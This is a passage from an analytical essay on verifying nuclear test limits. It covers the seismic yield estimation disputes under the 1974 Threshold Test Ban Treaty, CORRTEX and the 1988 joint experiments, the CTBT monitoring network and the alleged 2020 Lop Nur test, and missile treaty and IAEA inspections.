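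The delegations left the size of the limit to the two leaders, who signed on 3 July. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine (1993), whose article *The Politics of Verification* shares its title with Gallagher's book, trace how the limit rose. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised it to 150, because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower.

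Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, so verification probably had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons. That limit disrupted the American weapons programme least. It also removed a Soviet advantage, because the Soviet Union could set off its biggest explosions on a remote Arctic island, while large tests in Nevada were damaging buildings in Las Vegas.

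The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory testified in 1987 that the large American tests before the limit took effect had produced enough data to certify the warheads of the new MX and Trident II missiles. The director added that the United States normally assumed the Soviets had done the same. A test slightly over the limit would therefore have gained either side little in the first years.

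The negotiators also knew that even a bomb's designers could not predict its yield exactly. The two governments recorded an understanding, which became known as the "whoops" clause, that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations but would be a reason for consultation.

### A limit without its data

Under the treaty's 1974 protocol, each government would describe the rock in every geologically distinct part of its test sites, including its density, its water content and the speed of seismic waves through it. For each area it would also give the yield, date, time, depth and location of two past tests, as close to 150 kilotons as possible and no smaller than 15. Seismologists who know the yield of one explosion and have its seismic record can calibrate their estimates for others in the same rock.

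The two governments had to exchange data only on ratification. The protocol allowed each side to study the other's data before then, but the governments did not complete the exchange until June 1988.

Gerald Ford sent the treaty to the Senate for ratification in July 1976, but Jimmy Carter withdrew it because he wanted a complete test ban. According to van der Vink and Paine, supporters of a full ban feared that opponents would attach conditions to the treaty that ruled out such a ban. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so a third of the senators plus one could insist on those conditions. The Reagan administration sent the treaty back in January 1987, and the Senate again failed to approve it. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, attributes this at least partly to doubts that anyone could measure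 Soviet explosions accurately enough.

The process was circular because senators wanted better measurements before they ratified, and ratification would have released the data that improved them. Ifft calls it "bizarre" that both sides accepted the limit without the verification rules that everyone thought it needed.

The limit stayed in place for two reasons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each government separately announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit until the treaty was ratified. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also requires a state that has signed a treaty and has not renounced it to refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. Between the start of the limit and ratification, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

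### From a tremor to a yield

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. First they calculate the explosion's magnitude from its P waves, the first waves to reach a distant station, which travel through the earth much as sound travels through air:

magnitude = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the size of the largest wave in the first few seconds, in nanometres of ground movement, T is the length of one cycle of that wave in seconds, and C corrects for distance. Analysts average the result over many stations. Then they convert it to a yield, in kilotons, with a second formula:

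magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants a and b are estimated from explosions of known yield. The United States based its values on its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and it kept those values secret.

The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy in an explosion's seismic waves. The main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so the same bomb causes a larger tremor there. An analyst who treats a tremor from Kazakhstan as if it came from Nevada will overestimate the bomb's yield.

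American scientists knew about this problem before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded a device called LONGSHOT under an Alaskan island and announced a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula estimated the yield at 300.

The bias correction should remove this error, but magnitude is logarithmic, so a small mistake in the correction causes a large one in the estimated yield. If b is 0.75, a value chosen for illustration, the LONGSHOT error was only about 0.43 magnitude units. Correcting for half of it would still give about 155 kilotons for an 80-kiloton bomb. If the bias in Kazakhstan were as large as in Alaska, correcting for only half of it would make a typical test of more than about 77 kilotons appear to break the 150-kiloton limit.

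The US Air Force made a mistake of this kind. When the limit took effect in 1976, its monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's yield estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one about half as large as the seismic data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure it did not underestimate a Soviet test, and accepted that some legal tests near the limit would look illegal. British seismologists corrected more fully for the geology and got lower yields. Ifft says the "yield wars" between the two countries' experts went on for years before the British estimates won acceptance.

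### What a factor of two means

Even with the right correction, seismic estimates of a test's yield vary. American officials described theirs as accurate to a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half between 118 and 190.

The table shows how often an explosion would appear legal if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are independent from one test to the next.

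| Actual yield (kilotons) | Chance that one test reads 150 or less | Chance that five such tests all do |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 |
| 175 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 250 |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 300 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 100 million |

The last figure is only rough, because real errors rarely follow the bell curve so far from the middle. But a government that planned a series of 200-kiloton tests could not expect all of them to pass as legal. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor of two on similar reasoning. They thought they would notice sustained testing above the limit, and that a single unnoticed violation would bring little advantage.

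In one way the table makes cheating look harder than it was, because a cheat needs only a reading low enough to pass as a measurement error, even if it is above 150 kilotons. If the other side protests only at readings above 300, which a legal 150-kiloton test would produce one time in 40, a 200-kiloton test would escape protest about seven times in eight. A series of five such tests would escape protest entirely about half the time. If the other side protested at every reading above 150, it would catch more cheats, but it would also make accusations over half of all legal tests at exactly 150 kilotons.

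Averaging many tests reduces this problem. The average reading of twenty 200-kiloton tests should fall between about 171 and 234 kilotons, which is clearly over the limit.

But averaging doesn't help against a bias that all the readings share. If analysts corrected too much for the geology and their estimates came out a quarter too low, five 200-kiloton tests would all read 150 or less one time in 32, compared with one in 2,600 in the table. If they corrected too little and their estimates came out a third too high, about four in five legal 150-kiloton tests would appear to break the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the official factor of two combined random scatter with doubt about the bias, because the United States had never calibrated the Soviet site. Officials therefore presented some of the doubt about the bias as scatter.

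Calibration with explosions of known yield reduces the bias, which is why the missing data mattered so much. Analysts can reduce the scatter by combining independent measurements, such as those of P waves, surface waves and waves trapped in the earth's crust. If each measurement is uncertain by a factor of two, combining two reduces that factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. In 1988 most seismologists thought newer methods could already bring the uncertainty for Soviet tests near 150 kilotons close to a factor of 1.5. They expected calibration to reduce it to about 1.3, as low as for American tests in Nevada.

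### The charge of "likely" violation

The two governments first raised their suspicions in private. By April 1985 Washington had sent Moscow 13 inquiries about tests that seemed too large, and Moscow had sent Washington eight. The Reagan administration also accused the Soviets publicly, telling Congress that a number of their tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and that the same methods put about as many American tests over it. Some estimates above the limit are normal when a country tests up to it. All the estimates, Soviet and American, fell within the range scientists would expect if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons. Statistical studies, including one by the Livermore laboratory, also found that Soviet testing was consistent with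 the limit.

In June 1988 the head of the US arms control agency, William Burns, told a congressional committee that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt but could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating," he added. He was treating the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a breach.

Robert Barker, a former weapons designer who had led the American side in the test limitation talks, made a better case that October in a debate with Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group (Barker and Cochran 1988, *Nuclear Testing*). Barker said that seismologists had changed their formula several times since 1974, and that the original one would have shown beyond doubt that the Soviets were breaking the treaty. He added that until the previous month the United States had not had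 a trustworthy yield for a single Soviet test, so nobody could know how accurate the estimates were. He also said that the administration had not based its judgement on seismic evidence alone.

The first two points are reasonable. A formula that changes several times in 14 years is reason for caution about the error claimed for its latest version. But these points support a verdict of "unknown", and Barker nearly conceded this when he said that a harsh critic could say the administration "went overboard", since the data couldn't show whether the Soviets had complied. Cochran asked how the government could allege a violation using a technique it did not trust. Barker answered that the government had made the best judgement it could from bad data.

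The point about other evidence can't be tested from public sources. It is in tension with a Defense Intelligence Agency review panel's finding, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, that seismic evidence was the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields.

Officials also described the uncertainty badly. Barker told senators in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300". In fact, there was a 95 per cent probability that the yield lay between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about a 2.5 per cent chance that it exceeded 300. In its first report on Soviet compliance, in February 1990, the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and said that "past evidence suggested" a number of tests had exceeded the limit.

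### A cable beside the bomb

In 1986 Ronald Reagan proposed to Mikhail Gorbachev that their countries first strengthen the verification of the 1974 treaty and its companion on peaceful explosions, and then negotiate further limits on testing one step at a time. Gorbachev agreed. To strengthen verification, the United States proposed CORRTEX, a method that measures an explosion from a few metres away.

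Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the shaft that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, shortening it. Equipment at the surface records how quickly the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second, which gives the speed of the wave. A larger explosion drives a faster wave through the same rock, so analysts can calculate the yield.

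The method has its own errors. At a depth of 700 metres, misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one metre changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The result also depends on which part of the recording analysts use. For Piledriver, an American test in granite with an announced yield of 62 kilotons, a recording window of 4.5 milliseconds gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110. A window of 3.7 milliseconds gave an average of 60, but analysts knew to choose it only because they had experience with similar tests.

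The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX had an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in rock familiar to American testers. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could match this once the Soviet site was calibrated. Its study also describes how the required standard changed over time. In 1974 the government accepted a factor of two at a lower confidence level, or about 2.5 by the later convention. By 1988 officials demanded 1.3, and many people suspected they chose that figure because CORRTEX could meet it.

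CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because monitors have to place their cable beside the bomb in advance. It could help verify the 150-kiloton limit but was almost useless for verifying a complete ban. The Soviets initially objected that Americans so close to a test shaft could spy on their weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Coe and Vaynman's model centres on this fear. Moscow dropped the objection in December 1987.

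### Two explosions in 1988

The two governments decided to try the methods on each other's tests before writing them into the treaty. For the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists watched the American Kearsarge test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both explosions were meant to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons.

In Nevada, CORRTEX cables measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite. Distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the limit, but TASS ran the story under a headline about an American "violation".

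With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, measurements of a 140-kiloton test can range from about 108 to 182 kilotons, so the two results don't conflict and neither proves a breach. But American officials accepted a margin of error for their own test that they had been reluctant to accept for Soviet ones. The true yield is still in doubt. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said in 2005 that it had been 180 kilotons. If he was right, the cable measurements were more accurate than the seismic ones.

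Mikhailov also said that personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes another Soviet participant, Evgeny Avrorin, who remembered an American at Semipalatinsk saying that, having met the people there, he could not imagine how the two countries could start a war.

Outside scientists gained less from the experiment. The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of the Semipalatinsk explosion and five earlier tests. Washington refused to publish them, although van der Vink and Paine say Moscow had given permission. A lawsuit to obtain them failed. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many other tests. Researchers also had readings from a seismic array in Norway for four of these, and all four agreed with the published yields to within 30 per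 cent. That matches the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, though four tests are a small sample.

### The protocol that arrived after the last Soviet test

In June 1990 the two sides signed a new protocol, which required notice of every test. The other side could send inspectors to tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and could measure the yield with CORRTEX if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. It could also record specified tests at three seismic stations on the testing country's territory. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), the success of the 1988 experiments made ratification possible. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December.

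The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, seven weeks earlier. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992, but the Americans never used the monitoring rights they had spent years demanding. The Soviet Union tested under the limit only during the years when the protocol was missing.

### Why it took sixteen years

Van der Vink and Paine blame American politics. Supporters of a full ban thought that ratifying the 1974 treaty would distract from their goal, while opponents feared it would be the first step towards a ban, so both had reasons not to push for ratification. The opponents later found arguments about verification useful. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, because time spent on monitoring methods that were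 useless for a full ban would help postpone one.

The United States also passed up chances to collect better data. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, but the United States withdrew it under the export controls it imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 stations in the Soviet Union, while officials complained that seismologists had no hard data from the country. By then the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group, had already installed three stations around the Kazakh test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

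Their account may be partial, since both men favoured a full ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which was also a plaintiff in the failed lawsuit. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their account is not independent of it. Barker said that several experts on the study's advisory panel thought its tone too optimistic about monitoring lower limits. But when a congressional committee asked the administration for technical evidence against the study, it received none. Barker was also open about his view that a full ban had to wait until the country no longer depended on nuclear weapons.

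Barker still had a good technical argument. A seismic station inside the Soviet Union would have recorded clearer waves, but the United States could not have worked out a bomb's yield from them without first calibrating the site with tests of known yield. Under the 1974 protocol it would have had to trust Moscow's declared figures, and a government that understated the yields of its calibration tests could make all its later tests look smaller. Many experts doubted the value of the exchange for this reason. The Office of Technology Assessment itself suggested using CORRTEX to confirm the yields of a few calibration shots. The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether to use the cable at every large test or only once or twice, to make seismic readings trustworthy.

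Ifft partly supports both sides. He confirms that the treaty "never had much of a constituency", for much the same reasons that van der Vink and Paine give, but he also remembers a real measurement problem. Scientists had warned the White House that seismic estimates would be uncertain, but it was still unprepared for the charges in the newspapers. He concludes that governments must answer charges of cheating promptly, because unresolved public charges can badly damage even a well-designed agreement.

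The timing suggests that politics prolonged the delay more than physics did. The United States had known about the bias since the 1960s, and the two sides exchanged the calibration data in 1988, two years before they ratified, so the protocol's circular rule did not prevent the exchange. The improvement came after Gorbachev had opened Soviet test sites and Reagan had an interest in showing progress short of a full ban. Drafters can at least remove this excuse for delay by requiring the calibration data on signature or on the day the limit takes effect.

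The Office of Technology Assessment sketched another way to do this for a future treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union would begin by limiting tests to 10 kilotons, which existing methods could monitor well. They would immediately build a network designed to check a limit of one or two kilotons, with stations across the Soviet Union and calibration explosions at each test site. After some years of operation, they would know how well the network worked, and at regular reviews they could lower the limit to whatever level it had proved able to verify. The two countries never negotiated such a treaty.

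## Building a monitoring network before the treaty is in force

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment sketched a treaty that would set up a monitoring network first. Governments never adopted such a treaty, but seismologists in Geneva had been designing a worldwide network since 1976, 18 years before governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The network now has stations in more than 90 countries, although the treaty is still not in force.

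### Three rehearsals

On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to create the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, seismologists nominated by governments, worked out how countries could cooperate to detect nuclear tests and left the treaty itself to the diplomats. This division of labour probably helped the group survive. It kept meeting after the American, Soviet and British talks on a full ban ended in 1980, and after Reagan shifted to calling such a ban a "long-term" goal in 1982 (Arms Control Association).

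The fullest account of the group's work is *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. NORSAR is a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, and for decades the US Defense Department paid for much of its work. The book is an insiders' history, as Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all of its twenty years.

In its first report, in 1978, the group proposed that more than 50 seismic stations send data to international data centres. Each station would routinely report a short summary of every tremor, with its arrival time, strength and main frequency. It would send the waveform, the full recording of the ground's movement, only on request. The group then tested its ideas three times.

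| Test | Stations | Data exchanged | Data centres | What the group learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | Summaries only | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | Equipment and standards needed more work |
| April to June 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | Summaries and pieces of waveform | The same three, and Canberra | One centre would be better than four, and the software was not good enough |
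| 1995 to 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary, with 60 countries taking part by the end | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, and others on request | Arlington only | The system could run every day, and its software went to the treaty's own data centre |

The tests came to include waveforms partly because Soviet policy changed. The Soviet Union had preferred to move in small steps, but in July 1986 its ambassador proposed exchanging waveforms. Digital recording and satellite links had also made the exchange practical, and in 1989 the group revised its design.

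The software had to work out which recordings came from the same event. If 60 stations each record ten tremors a day, a computer has 600 arrivals to sort into events. Older programs guessed a location and then tried different combinations of arrivals. In 1989 NORSAR's scientists reversed the procedure. Their program covers the map with a grid and calculates when waves from an event at each point would reach each station. If enough stations recorded an arrival at the right times, the program declares an event at that point. A version with a worldwide grid processed the data in the third test.

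That test relied on voluntary contributions. The Arlington centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year, which the United States paid. It began issuing daily bulletins in January 1995, in the middle of the treaty negotiations, so the diplomats could watch the system working while they drafted its rules. They adopted its main features, including the two classes of seismic station and the single international data centre, and modelled the treaty's other three sensor networks on the seismic one.

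### Operating ahead of the law

The treaty provides for 337 facilities, of which 321 are stations and 16 are laboratories that analyse radioactive samples. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives the number of stations for each monitoring method.

| Method | Stations | What the stations record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Tremors in the ground |
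| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases carried by the wind |

The first three methods can show that something exploded, and where. Only radioactive material can show directly that the explosion was nuclear, and a well-sealed underground test may release none.

The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna without waiting for the treaty to become binding. The commission began building the network, the International Monitoring System, in 1997 and certified the first station, in Norway, in 2000. By November 2021 it had certified 303 facilities, just under 90 per cent of the network. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission's staff, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that the network was more than 90 per cent complete, so work on the last tenth seems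 to be going slowly.

The data centre in Vienna analyses the recordings and shares them with all 188 signatories, but it has no authority to judge whether a state has broken the treaty. Each government has to decide for itself, which is harder without its own seismologists. NORSAR, for example, gives the Norwegian government detailed assessments that the Vienna staff are not allowed to provide.

This arrangement depends on the countries that host the stations. Norway's parliament decided in 1999 that the country should act as if the treaty were already in force. Russia is a stronger test because it withdrew its ratification in 2023. It still finished the last of its 32 facilities that December, and Floyd says it continues to send the data to Vienna. In a smaller project, NORSAR helped build a seismic array, a cluster of linked seismometers, at Apatity in northern Russia in 1992. But Ringdal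 and colleagues report that the array stopped sending recordings to Norway in September 2020, after Russia banned such transfers to foreign organisations.

On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, but the commission rehearsed them in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in November 2026. In a real inspection, analysts would first locate a suspicious event to within 1,000 square kilometres, roughly a circle 18 kilometres in radius, and inspectors would then search that area for traces of a nuclear explosion. The Namibian exercise involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). The organisers planted evidence of an invented test. One team inspected, another played the government under suspicion, and others played the states that had asked for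 the inspection. Such an exercise can find faults in equipment and procedures, but it can't show how a real government would treat inspectors at a working military site.

### How small a test the network can detect

In 1997 the National Research Council reported estimates that the finished network would reliably detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, if nobody tried to hide them. It added that one kiloton was not a formal design standard, because cost and the wish for even coverage had largely determined the design. Floyd now gives the threshold as 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

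North Korea's nuclear tests have been the best trial of the network. It detected all six, conducted between 2006 and 2017, as Floyd writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026). The first and smallest had a seismic magnitude of about 4.1, and most estimates put its yield below one kiloton. The next four measured roughly 4.5 to 5.1, which suggests yields from a few kilotons to perhaps 25. The last measured about 6.1, with estimates ranging from about 100 to 250 kilotons. But North Korea announced its tests and used the same site each time, so these detections are weaker evidence that the network would catch a state hiding a test somewhere new.

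The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small, and Floyd says that the network will never detect those close to zero. When Bill Clinton adopted the zero limit in August 1995, before the United States signed the treaty, he acknowledged that existing systems would not reliably detect very small tests and promised research to improve them. The negotiators of 1963 had left out the tests they could not check, but the negotiators of 1996 banned them anyway and provided for inspections and consultations to reduce doubts about compliance.

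According to the National Research Council, each one-unit reduction in the magnitude threshold for monitoring brings about ten times as many harmless events to examine. A one-kiloton explosion normally has a magnitude of 3.8 to 4.5, but setting it off in a large enough cavity, which scientists call decoupling, can reduce the magnitude to about 2.5. Lowering the threshold from 4.0 to 2.5 would mean sorting through roughly 30 times as many earthquakes and mining blasts. Experiments in Sweden in 2000 and 2001 confirmed that cavities muffle high-frequency waves less than low-frequency ones, so sensitive stations near a site have a better chance of detecting a decoupled explosion than distant ones.

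A network can also record an explosion without anyone recognising it. In September 1979 Soviet scientists exploded a bomb of about a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine to see whether it would clear dangerous methane. NORSAR's large array, 2,200 kilometres away, automatically recorded a tremor of magnitude 3.3, but the analyst thought the signal too poor to publish. The explosion became public only when the newspaper *Izvestia* reported it in 1992, and NORSAR's scientists then found the tremor in their old lists. Ringdal and colleagues believe that today's denser network would flag such an event as suspicious.

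### The tremor of 22 June 2020

The United States and China are now in a dispute over the gap below 500 tonnes. In late 2025 Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis", according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Russia replied that it would resume testing only if Washington did so first.

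In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, described the evidence for an alleged secret Chinese nuclear test. On 22 June 2020 a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, the Chinese test site some 700 kilometres away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports that Thomas DiNanno, another American official, said China had used decoupling to hide the explosion.

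The station belongs to the treaty's network, but its operators would not endorse the charge. They said it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and this data alone could not establish the cause. Ben Dando of NORSAR agreed with the Americans that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought a natural event was still possible.

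By the National Research Council's figures, the estimated yield depends heavily on whether the claim about a cavity is true. The figures imply that magnitude falls by about 0.8 when the yield falls to a tenth. If that relation holds for very small explosions, a magnitude of 2.75 means a yield of roughly 5 to 50 tonnes without concealment. With full decoupling, a bomb of about two kilotons could cause the same tremor. The seismic record isn't enough to determine which yield is right, or whether there was a bomb at all.

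NPR reports that satellite images show China expanding the Lop Nur site, but this proves little. The United States also works in its old test tunnels, where it explodes small amounts of plutonium without starting a chain reaction. A prompt inspection might have found radioactive gas or signs of digging, but more than five and a half years had passed by the time Yeaw spoke. The treaty was not in force in 2020, partly because neither the United States nor China had ratified it, so no government could have demanded an inspection.

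On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment to improve its own ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) links the experiment to the allegation against China in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

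### Nine missing ratifications

The Geneva conference that negotiated the treaty worked by consensus, and its talks ended on 9 August 1996 without agreement (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But any one of 44 named states, those with nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, can still block the treaty, because it enters into force only when all 44 have ratified it.

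By November 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, including only 35 of the 44 that must ratify it before it can enter into force. Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification, saying it did so to match the United States. Tonga signed and ratified in July 2026, but it is not one of the 44.

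The work of the Group of Scientific Experts gave the drafters a tested seismic system to copy, and they finished the text in under three years. But the preparation had taken almost two decades, and a few governments had paid for most of it.

Better monitoring did not bring the missing ratifications. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, the commission had not yet certified any stations, so senators had some reason to doubt the network. The network has since grown to more than 300 facilities and detected six North Korean tests, but no president has asked for another vote, although Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification. The first Trump administration refused to seek ratification but continued to support the network, so a government can value the monitoring and still reject the treaty.

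Opponents can still object that a state could hide a very small test. Inspections are the treaty's main answer, but they cannot begin until the remaining states ratify. Washington and Moscow faced a similar deadlock over the 1974 limit and resolved it by exchanging the calibration data before they ratified. Floyd proposes that China, Russia and the United States ratify the test ban together. Six other states would still have to ratify, including Iran. Its ambassador told the commission in November 2026 that attacks on Iran's nuclear sites could delay entry into force further, according to ABNA's *Diamnya lembaga-lembaga internasional tentang agresi terhadap Iran mempertanyakan kredibilitas mereka* (2026).

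## Judging whether weak verification will strengthen or stay weak

A government that signs a weakly verified agreement would like to know early whether verification will grow, as the test ban's monitoring network did, or stall, as its inspections have. Three agreements from around 1970 are useful to compare because they all began with limited checking and then developed differently. The American and Soviet missile treaties gained inspectors and later lost them. Inspection of civilian nuclear plants became much more intrusive after a scandal. The ban on biological weapons still has no verification system.

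### Missile treaties, 1972 to 2026

In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement, SALT I, that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspections. Each country relied on its own national technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such promises of non-interference and seven bans on concealment in their treaty data, all in two-party treaties.

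SALT I limited what satellites could count, such as missile silos, which take months to build and stay in place. Satellites can't see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, so SALT I didn't limit warheads, and both countries went on fitting several to each missile. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never in force, counted every missile of a given type as a multiple-warhead missile if the country had tested that type with several warheads.

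The 1972 treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries raised doubts in private. Moscow complained there that shelters over American silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States made the shelters smaller. The commission kept the agreements working but didn't bring in inspectors.

That took a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled a permitted missile with a similar first stage, so its shipments had to be checked. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. START I, signed in 1991, cut long-range weapons and added about a dozen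 kinds of inspection. It also required each side to share the data its missiles transmitted during test flights.

Monitoring of U.S. and Russian nuclear weapons began to shrink well before the war in Ukraine. The next treaty between the two countries, in force from 2003, had fewer monitoring measures than START I, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), and relied on START I's inspections. When START I expired in December 2009, American inspectors left the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk, and for 14 months neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's long-range missiles.

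New START, in force from February 2011, restored inspections, up to 18 a year, and improved one type. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how a team could choose a missile at short notice and count the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. This was a practical answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem of access that reveals too much.

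The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges. Putin said Russia would not resume them unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Washington then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. The State Department detected no large Russian buildup beyond the treaty's limits, but it reported three years running that it could not confirm Russia was within the warhead limit, according to a Nuclear Threat Initiative fact sheet. Its report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, said Russia might have exceeded that limit by a small number of warheads for part of the year.

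Up to ten inspections a year could include a warhead count. If 5 per cent of the missiles had carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors had chosen ten missiles a year at random, they would have had a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year and a 79 per cent chance over three years. Without inspections, a government has to rely on spies and on chance satellite images of missiles being loaded.

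In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep the numerical limits for another year without verification, which would have been a weaker arrangement than the one in 1972. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without such a deal. American officials argued that the lapse reflected reality, since the United States now faces more than one nuclear rival (RFE/RL). Trump wants China in the next treaty, and Beijing refuses because its arsenal is much smaller.

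Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, calls the treaty's standing commission "all-important" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* and notes that every nuclear arms control treaty has had one. But Russia called off the commission's session in November 2022, so it could not even discuss the dispute. Satellite monitoring of the silos continues because it requires no one's permission.

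### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Under the standard agreement, which the agency's board approved in 1971, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check that none has gone missing. West Germany and Japan, whose nuclear industries feared losing trade secrets, had pressed to limit inspectors' access, and routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared plants.

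Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency far wider powers in Iraq, and inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier safeguards had missed the programme while working as designed, because their purpose was to check declared material.

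In 1992 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that inspectors should check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. They soon had to do this in North Korea, where they wiped surfaces in the plutonium plant with cloth and sent the samples to laboratories. The laboratories found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused.

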